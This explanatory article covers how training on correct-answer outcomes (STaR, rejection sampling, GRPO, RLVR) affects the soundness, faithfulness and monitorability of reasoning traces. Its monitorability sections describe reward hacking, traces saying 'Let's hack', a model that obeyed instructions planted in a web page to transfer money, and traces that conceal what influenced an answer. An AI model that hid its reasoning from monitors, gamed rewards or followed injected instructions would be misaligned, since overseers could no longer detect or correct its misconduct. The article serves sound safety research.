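# What training on correct-answer reasoning does to the readability and honesty of AI reasoning traces

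## Reasoning traces and what it means for them to be readable and honest

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers train many models on traces that the models themselves produced, and they commonly choose among those traces with an outcome filter, which keeps or rewards a trace only if its final answer is correct. A program can quickly compare an answer with an answer key, whereas grading the reasoning takes skill and time. But the filter does not check the reasoning, so researchers have begun to study what such training does to the text: whether the steps remain valid, whether the answer depends on them, whether they mention what influenced the answer, and whether a person can still follow them.

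### Models, samples and rewards

A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The finished text is called a sample, and running the model again on the same question may produce a different one.

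The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set a model's weights. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. In fine-tuning, they adjust the weights further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model produces samples, each sample gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring samples more probable. If a program or answer key determines the score, as is possible in maths and coding, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR is the current form of a training loop that goes back to a 2022 method called STaR.

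The survey also includes a riddle about something "dark as night in the morning light" that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answered "sugar cube" and then justified the answer line by line, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. A model with a trace considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly settling on the coffee bean, but its trace contained a logical error. In one sentence, the model judged that the pencil and the candle fit well because being up high and being drowned have little to do with them, which is a reason they fit badly.

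In 2022, users got reasoning traces by asking models to think step by step, which improved the models' performance on simple logic and maths problems. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write traces without being asked. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* points out that the public rarely sees these traces because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic withhold the raw text. Any summary shown to users may be clearer or tidier than the trace itself.

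Given a question $x$, a model with weights $\theta$ first draws a trace $c$ from $p_\theta(c \mid x)$ and then an answer $a$ from $p_\theta(a \mid x, c)$. The answer can therefore depend on the question, the trace, or both.

### Four properties, and four ways to be right

People who call a trace "good reasoning" may have any of four properties in mind. A trace is *sound* if its steps are true and lead to the answer. The answer *causally depends* on the trace if cutting or altering the trace would change the answer. A trace is *honest* if it does not hide or misstate what influenced the answer, and it can be dishonest in this sense without any intent to deceive. A trace is *legible* if a person or another model can follow it.

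Even for a small sum, a trace can have some of these four properties and lack others. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) reproduces a trace in which a model with 175 billion weights works out 264 + 964. It splits 964 into 900 and 64, adds the 900 to get 1164, adds the 64, and answers 1228. The four invented traces below all reach the same answer, but each lacks one property and has the other three.

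| What fails | Invented trace | What is also true of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 260 + 960 = 1210. The leftover 4 and 4 make 18. 1210 + 18 = 1228. | It takes its answer from the last line. |
| Causal dependence | From memory, this comes to 1228. As a check: 264 + 900 = 1164, and 1164 + 64 = 1228. | It still answers 1228 if someone deletes the trace or changes the figures in it. |
| Honesty | 264 + 900 = 1164. 1164 + 64 = 1228. | It takes its answer from the last line, but the prompt contained a note giving the answer as 1228. If the note gives 1238, the model writes 1174 in the middle and answers 1238. |
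| Legibility | vel 4 4 8; marn 6 6 2 ku; tesh 2 9 ku 12; 1228. | It takes its answer from this working, and uses the made-up words consistently for units, tens, hundreds and "carry one". |

In the unsound trace, one line is ten too low and the next is ten too high, so the errors cancel. Real models also reach right answers despite wrong steps. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) examined how models recover from errors in their own traces and found evidence that faithful and unfaithful recoveries come from distinct mechanisms.

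A reader who has only the text can catch the bad arithmetic and the private code, but not the omitted note, because that trace is exactly what a careful pupil would write. Detecting the omission requires changing the note and running the model again. Testing for causal dependence also requires an experiment, this time on the trace, and researchers have several formal measures of that dependence. Grading against an answer key gives all four traces full marks.

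### Faithfulness and monitorability

Two further terms are common in the research literature, and each overlaps with more than one of the four properties. A trace is *faithful* if it correctly represents what produced the answer. The usual reference is Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which predates reasoning models and covers explanations of all kinds. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than with none. They argue that people's opinions of an explanation's quality cannot test its faithfulness, because people who could tell whether it matched the model's workings would not need it. They also wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter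 of degree, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample.

By this definition, the trace with the cancelling errors is faithful, because its incorrect sums did produce the answer. The trace in private code is faithful too. So is the trace where the model recalls 1228 from memory, because it presents its working only as a check, and the answer does not depend on that working. It would be unfaithful if it presented the same working as the source of the answer. The trace that leaves out the note is unfaithful.

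Authors define faithfulness in different ways. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses a definition close to the one above and looks for failures in contradictory behaviour, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically opposed questions about which of two places is further south. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measures causal dependence by counting how often a model's answer changes once it has written a trace. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, formalise another approach, which is to change the factor that the trace named as decisive and check whether the new answer is the one a reader of the trace would expect.

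The choice of faithfulness measure affects the result, so two papers that both report a percentage of "faithful" traces may have counted quite different things. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures gave different results on the same data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, examines whether training a model to do better on one measure helps it on the others. It finds an asymmetric link between "contextual" measures and "parametric" ones, which remove knowledge from the weights, and recommends using the measures together.

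*Monitorability* is how well an observer reading the trace can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, so it depends on who is observing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses this more practical notion because nobody can yet interpret a network's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly. The paper scores two components from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the user could follow the reasoning, so confused or mistaken reasoning can still earn full marks. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the same output. The column addition in made-up words would score badly on legibility but, once someone had decoded it, perfectly on coverage.

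Some organisations use the term more broadly. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, includes a system's actions and outputs in the evidence, as well as its trace.

Monitorability does not require full faithfulness. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a trace can be useful evidence even when it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. A single line about tampering with a test would be enough to alert a monitor, even if the rest of the trace were made up. The paper describes tests of whether a monitor can find signs that a planted change in the input swayed the model, and of whether it can identify a valid path to a correct answer. It also describes tests for reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, for instance on coding problems that have no legitimate solution.

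### What people want from a trace

Checking an answer requires the least from a reasoning trace, which only has to be sound and legible. If the trace contains a complete proof that a reader can follow, the conclusion holds regardless of what happened inside the network. To help find the source of an error, the trace must also show the steps that the answer depended on, because correcting a step that the answer did not depend on will not change the answer.

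Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants models to reach right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in fields where nobody can readily check the result. She granted that AlphaFold, Google's protein-structure predictor, is useful although its workings are opaque. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI puts less weight on the reasons, and told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what the models can do. Mitchell's view seems better when there is no answer key, because the trace may then be most of what a user has to go on.

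The third use of reasoning traces is noticing misconduct. The main statement of this idea is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It recommends automated monitors that read a model's trace and flag suspicious passages, so that the developer can block a response, substitute a safer action or investigate. It gives two reasons to expect traces to contain incriminating text.

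One reason traces can reveal a model's reasoning is that long reasoning has to pass through them. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass each token up through a fixed stack of layers. Information never travels back down the stack, so a result computed near the top can reach the bottom again only if the model writes it out as text, which becomes input for the next pass. Any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must therefore use the trace as working memory. Because models learn from human language in pre-training, they tend to use that memory in a way people can read. However, tokens could in principle carry meanings that nobody can decode, and a trace could contain only the harmless part of the reasoning while the rest stayed in the network's internal activity.

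The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when the task does not require it. The paper quotes traces with phrases such as "Let's hack" and, from a model that had obeyed instructions planted in a web page, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". It is unclear how many of these models revealed their misbehavior because they needed to write out their reasoning, and how many did so out of habit. A model can lose the habit without losing any ability, so when it can do a task without writing anything down, a trace that shows no misbehavior is only weak evidence that it behaved well.

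Work from late 2026 suggests that both supports are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without a trace and how much they can control what their traces contain. Better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their traces. The authors expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on the UK institute's tests of unreleased models and reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the authors had anticipated.

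### What the filter leaves out

In the notation above, an outcome filter computes a reward $r(x, a)$, which is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, and does not take the trace $c$ as an input. Korbak and colleagues find this hopeful because training that rewards only the answer puts no direct pressure on the trace to look acceptable, so the trace may contain things that a model learns to keep out of its final output, such as an intention to cheat. They also warn that nothing in the reward favours readable English, so the text could drift away from it with enough training of this kind.

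How the filter changes the mix of traces is a matter of simple probability. For any property $s$ that a trace may have, its share among the traces that pass is

$$P(s \mid \text{correct}) = P(s)\,\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid s)}{P(\text{correct})}.$$

Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of 100 traces are sound, and that 90% of the sound traces and 30% of the unsound ones end in the right answer. A filter that keeps only traces with right answers would keep 45 sound traces and 15 unsound ones, raising the sound share from a half to three quarters. Now suppose that half of the traces mention a note in the prompt and half conceal it, and that 60% of each group end in the right answer. The filter would keep 30 of each, leaving the share of honest traces unchanged. If the concealing traces were right slightly more often, for whatever reason, filtering would raise their share, and repeated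 rounds would raise it further.

Selection is only part of the process, because the same weights produce both the trace and the answer, so training that changes one can change the other. Still, the formula shows that the filter favours any property that coincides with correct answers, whether or not it helps produce them. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning might give models an incentive to write faithful traces, "but I would say the chances are not very high". Experiments are needed to determine whether outcome filters in practice favour reasoning that produces correct answers or text that merely accompanies them, and the result may differ from one property to the next.

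## The training loop, from STaR to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Before 2022, developers had two main ways to get reasoning traces out of a model. They could fine-tune it on thousands of traces written by people or generated from hand-made templates. Or they could put a few worked examples in the prompt, which usually left the model less accurate than one fine-tuned to answer directly. *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had the model write its own training traces and kept those that reached the correct answer. Later methods sample more traces, more often, and in some cases learn from the failures too, but they still judge traces by their final answers.

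### One round of STaR

STaR needs a pre-trained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten questions with the reasoning already written out. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion weights. A round has four steps:

1. The model gets the worked examples followed by a new question, and writes a trace (the paper's word is "rationale") and an answer.
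2. A program compares the answer with the key. If they match, it keeps the question, trace and answer. If not, it discards the trace.
3. The developer fine-tunes the original pre-trained model on everything the program kept.
4. The fine-tuned model writes new traces for the questions, and the loop repeats until accuracy stops rising.

Step 3 goes back to the original model to avoid overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Each round therefore passes only text to the next. Each new model solves some questions that the last one missed, so the collection grows. In step 1 the model always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling at random, which gives one trace per question per round. More random sampling is a way to get more training data, but it let in more right answers with wrong reasoning and produced worse models.

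The method is based on the paper's explicit assumption that traces leading to correct answers are better than traces leading to wrong ones. Nobody reads the traces during training, which the paper lists as one of the method's advantages. The assumption can hold only on average, since the paper's appendix includes correct answers with circular or irrelevant arguments.

The main scores are below. CommonsenseQA consists of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K of grade-school word problems.

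| How GPT-J was prepared | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, this almost equalled the 73.0% scored by GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, after fine-tuning on answers alone. These scores are now dated. Two years later, the 70-billion-weight model in *Tulu 3* (2024) scored 93.5% on GSM8K.

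Zelikman and colleagues also ran a small study of how the traces read. They took 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR training (without rationalization), and added human-written explanations from an earlier dataset. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked the three explanations for ten of the questions. They were 30% more likely to rank the STaR trace above the untrained model's trace than the reverse (p = .039), and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human explanation (p < .001). The second result is weak evidence of quality because the human explanations were poor, and one was a meaningless string of capitals about Pokémon cards. The raters were also told which answer was correct and asked how well each explanation justified it, so the study measured plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense and could not test faithfulness.

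### Rationalization

A question that the model always gets wrong never contributes a training example, so under the basic loop the model eventually stops solving new questions. Zelikman and colleagues therefore put the correct answer in the prompt for these questions and had the model write a trace in the usual style, a method they called rationalization. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct among the five options. The model wrote that the answer should be where grocery items go before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense. If the final answer matches the key, the program deletes the mark from the question and adds the trace to the training set, as if the model had worked it out unaided.

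Rationalization sped up learning on some tasks. In column addition, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, whereas without rationalization the model had to master numbers of one length before it could learn to add longer ones. On GSM8K, rationalization made little difference and supplied traces for only 0.5% of the training questions.

In rationalization, the model is given the answer and writes reasoning that leads to it, so the text reads like a derivation even though its conclusion was fixed in advance. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to write the same kind of reasoning when it is not given the answer.

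STaR's rationalization step does not directly teach a model to conceal a hint, because the hint is removed before training. One variant came closer to doing so. Zelikman and colleagues left hints in some training examples so that the model could still rationalize in later rounds, and the model apparently learned that the hinted answer is always the final one. When asked where Billy had been waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, then concluded "train station". This matches the answer key, so the trace would pass a filter that checks only the final answer, although its only argument supports a different option.

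A newer method, on-policy self-distillation, also uses an answer that the model will not have later. Robert and Qader (2026) describe it in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. The model first writes a trace unaided. A copy of the model with the reference solution in its prompt then computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in the trace, and training moves the unaided model towards those probabilities. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) reproduces one such prompt, which directs the informed copy to use the reference but adds, "do not mention that a reference was provided". There is a fair reason for this, since the unaided model has no reference and a trace that cited one would be false. The same defence applies to rationalization, but leaving out any mention of the answer does not make the reasoning more like that of a solver who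 has yet to find it.

The missing part seems to be the search for a solution. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a reasoning model with 7 billion weights on 800 correct traces that it had written unaided, and another copy on 800 correct traces that it had written with a full solution in the prompt. An outcome filter would accept both sets. On AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, the model scored 54.8% before fine-tuning, 51.0% after training on the unaided traces and 20.2% after training on the guided ones.

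The guided traces were much shorter, at about 2,000 tokens against 12,000, and expressed far less doubt. On a set of 100 problems, Kim and colleagues counted 182.5 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" per unaided trace and 8.8 per guided one. Because length and doubt fell together, we can't tell which loss lowered the scores. When the prompt contained only the solution's short final write-up, without the preceding reasoning, the count was still 159.8 per trace. STaR's hint is a bare answer, so its effect on style may be milder than the AIME result suggests. However, in preliminary experiments reported in *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that rationalization substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning, and they left it out of their own method.

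### Why filtering is a form of reinforcement learning

The answer key contains answers but no traces. In statistical terms the trace is a latent variable, something that the model passes through on the way to its answer and that the data do not specify. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $x$ is a sum over every trace $c$ it might write:

$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \sum_c p_\theta(c \mid x)\, p_\theta(a \mid x, c).$$

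Zelikman and colleagues write $r$ for the trace and $y$ for the answer, so their version is $p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, r)$. There are too many possible traces to compute this sum exactly, but a program can estimate it by sampling.

Let $a^*$ be the correct answer and let $J$ be the probability that a sampled answer equals it. To raise $J$, training needs its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient can be written as an average over the model's own samples:

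$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{c,a \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,\mathbb{1}(a = a^*)\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c, a \mid x)\,\big].$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}(a = a^*)$ is the outcome filter's reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other factor is the direction that makes this trace and answer more probable, the same direction as an ordinary fine-tuning step on that text. Wrong samples contribute nothing and correct ones become training examples, so an outcome filter followed by fine-tuning is a simple policy gradient method. (The policy is what chooses actions, here the model, whose actions are tokens.) STaR only approximates the formula, because it takes the most probable trace instead of a random one and makes many updates on the same batch.

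The methods differ in how much they stress questions of different difficulty. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular algorithms all raise some increasing function of the success rate $p$. The plain policy gradient above raises $p$ itself. Filtering until a fixed number of correct samples has turned up raises $\log p$. GRPO, a widely used algorithm described below, raises approximately $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of each function gives the weight on a question:

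| Success rate on the question | Plain policy gradient | Filtering | GRPO (idealised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

Researchers disagree somewhat about which function of $p$ is best. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the logarithm, the standard objective elsewhere in machine learning. It proves that the gradient of the logarithm is the average over successful traces only, and reports better results than GRPO in every setting it tested. Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer any of the functions to $p$ itself, and noted that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same optimum under all of them, where it always answers correctly.

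All of these functions depend on the traces only through the total probability of a correct answer, and this matters more for the quality of reasoning than the choice of function. A model that always reaches the answer by a valid proof therefore gets the same value as one that always reaches it through errors that cancel out. Which of the two a developer gets depends on what the model wrote before training and on which traces training happened to sample.

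The earlier formula for how a filter changes the mix of traces also applies to a single trace $c$. On a given question, filtering multiplies the trace's share by $p_\theta(a^* \mid x, c) / p_\theta(a^* \mid x)$. If the model would give the right answer with the same probability whatever it had written, this ratio is 1 for every trace, and filtering leaves the mix unchanged on average. Filtering therefore favors some traces over others only if the model's answer causally depends on what it wrote. The favored traces need not contain sound reasoning, because the ratio exceeds 1 for any trace that makes the correct answer more likely than usual, including one that does so by stating the answer in its first line.

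Rationalization can be seen as an attempt to sample directly from the filtered mix, $p_\theta(c \mid x, a^*)$, by showing the model $a^*$. But the traces a model writes after seeing the answer may not follow that distribution, and STaR does not reweight them to correct for the difference. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) starts from the latent-variable view and trains on an average over many possible traces.

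### Expert iteration, rejection sampling and ReST-EM

STaR's loop has a precedent in expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017. A fast policy and a slow search together find better moves than the policy would alone, the policy learns to imitate them, and the cycle repeats. STaR replaces the search with a fixed check against the answer key.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), from 2023, runs the loop once. The model generates many random samples per question, a program keeps the ones with correct answers, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those.

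ReST-EM, the method in Singh and colleagues, repeats the pass. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating latent variables and refitting the model. Here the first step is to sample and filter solutions, and the second is to fine-tune on them. Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions for each mathematics question and 64 for each programming question. They kept at most ten correct solutions per question so that easy questions would not dominate the training set.

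Repeating the training loop modestly improved the mathematics results of Google's PaLM 2 models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the largest model scored 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples per question. In programming, a second round made the results worse, probably because the models overfit the small set of 2,342 training problems.

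### GRPO and RLVR

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The usual algorithm at the time, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect, so that it can tell whether a sample did better or worse than expected. GRPO does without that network and compares each sample with others on the same question. The model draws a group of $G$ traces with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each trace gets a score called the advantage:

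$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training makes traces with positive advantage more probable and traces with negative advantage less so. Take eight traces, two of them correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, taken over all eight samples as in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct trace gets $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Other groups of eight work out as follows:

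| Correct traces | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

Rare outcomes get the largest scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates this, because the deviation is small when nearly all the answers agree.

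In this basic form, every token of a trace gets the same advantage. If a correct trace contains a good step, a false one, an irrelevant aside and a remark about a hint in the prompt, all four get +1.73. A good step in a wrong trace gets −0.58. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version in which another model scores the individual steps, but the answer key alone cannot provide such scores.

Tokens with the same advantage can have different weights. The original formula averages over the tokens of each trace before averaging over traces, so a token in a 1,000-token trace counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token trace. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most software libraries now weight all tokens equally.

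Uniform credit is crude, but it becomes more accurate over many groups. Suppose all eight traces in the example open with the same remark. The two correct traces push its probability up by $2 \times 1.73$, the six wrong ones push it down by $6 \times 0.58$, and the pushes cancel. If the remark instead opens both correct traces but only two of the wrong ones, the net push is $3.46 - 1.15 = +2.31$, so the remark becomes more probable even if it did nothing for the answer. Because the model draws its tokens at random, each group is a small randomised experiment on the effect of including the remark. With equal token weights and enough groups, coincidences average out, and the remark becomes more probable only if writing it raises the chance of a right answer.

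In theory, this kind of training favours text that helps to produce correct answers over text that merely accompanies them. But the groups are small, and the model uses the same weights for every question, so a habit picked up by chance or on one kind of question can spread to others. A false step that steers the model to the right answer is also reinforced as much as a valid one. STaR draws only one trace per question, so it can't compare traces for the same question, and the traces it keeps may differ from those it discards only because some questions were easier.

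The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3*, which trained openly available models on math problems and on instruction-following tasks that a program can check. The paper describes RLVR as a simplified form of earlier bootstrapping methods, including STaR. A verified answer earns a constant reward (10 in the *Tulu 3* runs), and any other answer earns 0. RLVR specifies the source of the reward but not the algorithm that uses it. *Tulu 3* used PPO, and the original GRPO runs used a trained reward model instead of verifiable rewards. According to Robert and Qader, combining GRPO-style algorithms with checkable answers became the dominant way to train reasoning models after DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

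### How the methods differ

| | Traces with wrong answers | Source of the samples | Starting weights | Limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Discarded, then a retry with the answer shown | Latest model, once per round | Original model every round | Restarting |
| RFT | Discarded | Initial model, once | Initial model | Only one round |
| ReST-EM | Discarded | Latest model, once per round | Base model every round | Restarting |
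| GRPO | Made less probable | Current model, at every step | Weights from the previous step | Clipping and an optional penalty |

*DeepSeekMath* tested the value of fresh samples by comparing ordinary RFT with an online version that samples from the model as it changes. The two performed similarly early in training, when the model had changed little, but the online version did clearly better later. GRPO did better still, but it also used graded scores from a reward model, whereas both forms of RFT used only the correctness of the answer.

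In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) removed that difference by giving GRPO and RFT the same questions and the same exact-match check. The model, which had 4 billion weights, had to filter and transform a range of integers and report one number. Training on the 73 questions that the untrained model sometimes solved led to 77.8% accuracy on held-out problems with GRPO and 66.9% with RFT, no better than the 67.3% before training. An RFT variant that drew new samples for each of three rounds reached 70.1%, recovering about 30% of the gap. Learning from failures could explain the other 70%, but some of it could also come from more frequent sampling, since GRPO drew new samples 300 times. Accuracy fell to 47.7% in a control run with random rewards, so GRPO's gain depended on the rewards being correct.

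Restarting from the base model discards the previous round's weights. The variants of RFT that *B-STaR* (2024) uses as baselines keep those weights by continuing from the last checkpoint. When Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on programming tasks, restarting gave similar results on the training benchmark and substantially better ones on another. The traces can still change between rounds with restarting, because the latest model generates the training text. In STaR, later traces became less like the original worked examples when those examples were not in the prompt.

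GRPO never restarts, so it limits drift in other ways. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction since sampling. Many versions also subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. The reward depends only on the answer, but the penalty covers every token of the trace, so it is the only term in the objective that resists changes, good or bad, in how the model writes. When *Tulu 3* weakened the penalty, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score across benchmarks usually fell. Chaudhry set the penalty to zero, so nothing in that objective kept the wording of the traces close to the original model's.

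## How often a correct answer comes with sound reasoning

An outcome filter can raise the share of sound traces without anyone reading them, as long as sound traces reach the right answer more often than unsound ones. The size of the effect depends mainly on how often unsound reasoning reaches the right answer, which is rare in a long sum and about half the time on a yes-or-no question.

### The effect of one round, and of several

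Suppose that a share $s$ of a model's traces is sound, and that a sound trace ends in the correct answer with probability $a$ and an unsound one with probability $g$. By the earlier formula for how a filter changes the mix of traces, the new sound share is

$$s' = \frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)g}.$$

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the number of sound traces for each unsound one:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{a}{g}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

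One round multiplies the odds by $a/g$. If the next model writes sound and unsound traces in the same proportion as its training data, the next round multiplies them by $a/g$ again. The table starts from $s = 0.5$ and $a = 0.9$.

| Unsound traces that end in the right answer ($g$) | Odds multiplied by | Sound share after one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 98% | over 99.9% |
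| 20% | 4.5 | 82% | 99% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 64% | 85% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 49% | 46% |

These numbers are illustrative, and real training breaks the assumptions behind them. The calculation assumes that every trace is either sound or unsound, that $a$ and $g$ are the same for every question, and that each new model copies the filtered mix exactly. The most doubtful assumption is that $g$ stays fixed from round to round. Training on a correct sample teaches the model the step from trace to answer as well as the trace, so a model can get better at reaching the right answer after bad reasoning.

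When $a = g$, filtering leaves the share of sound traces unchanged, and when $g$ exceeds $a$, filtering lowers it. The latter can happen when the answer key is wrong. For example, the official answer to the STaR question about Billy is "train station", so the filter would discard a trace that sensibly argued for the airport. A length limit could have a similar effect if sound reasoning takes longer and is cut off before the answer.

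The share of kept traces that are sound also depends on the share that were sound before filtering. On a hard question where only 1% of traces are sound and $g$ is 20%, the filter still multiplies the odds that a trace is sound by 4.5. But only 4% of the traces it keeps are sound, so what the model learns from that question comes almost entirely from lucky guesses.

### Lucky answers in STaR

The tasks in the STaR paper had very different values of $g$. In column addition, Zelikman and colleagues found that incorrect working was extremely likely to give an incorrect sum. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a random guess is right 20% of the time, and simple rules such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question reach about 30%. On yes-or-no questions, a random guess is right half the time. The paper lists these questions as a limitation because they yield many poor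 rationales, and it leaves open how to filter out the bad reasoning.

The CommonsenseQA traces in the appendix to Zelikman and colleagues' paper all have correct answers, but some contain poor reasoning. For a question about what a singer did after catching a foot on a wire, the trace begins, "The answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble", and concludes "stumble". Another question asks where people can gain knowledge other than from school or text, and the trace restates the question and answers "meeting" without giving a reason. In a third, which asks what a small dog is barking up after a squirrel has run home, the trace says that squirrels are not small dogs and answers "tree". Zelikman and colleagues call some of these patterns rare but give no counts, so the examples show that poor reasoning can pass a correct-answer filter but not how often it does.

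Their trial of more random sampling comes closer to a test. They raised the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, to 0.5 or 0.7, which let in more lucky answers and produced worse models. The formula suggests two reasons for this. More randomness causes more slips, which lowers $s$, and extra attempts at a hard question create more chances for a lucky answer.

The damage was clearest in arithmetic, where the model's workings gradually became meaningless and its accuracy stopped improving. This is surprising because $g$ should be low in arithmetic, but a low $g$ helps little if $s$ is also close to zero. GPT-J initially got under 1% of two-digit sums right, so there may have been too few sound workings to outnumber those that reached the right answer by luck.

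### Counting only correct answers with correct reasoning

By 2025 researchers were arguing about whether RLVR improved reasoning at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR using Pass@K, the probability that at least one of $K$ samples has the right answer. RLVR improved the score for a single sample, but with enough samples the base model overtook the trained one. The paper proposed that the correct lines of reasoning were already in the base model, and that training only made them more frequent.

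In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues replied that Pass@K gives credit for lucky guesses. The concern is reasonable for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once.

Their own measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample as a success only if both the answer and the trace are correct. Out of $G$ samples on a question, let $C$ have the right answer, and let $D$ of those also have a correct trace. Then

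$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-C}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}.$$

If 4 of 16 samples have the right answer and one of the four has a correct trace, Pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

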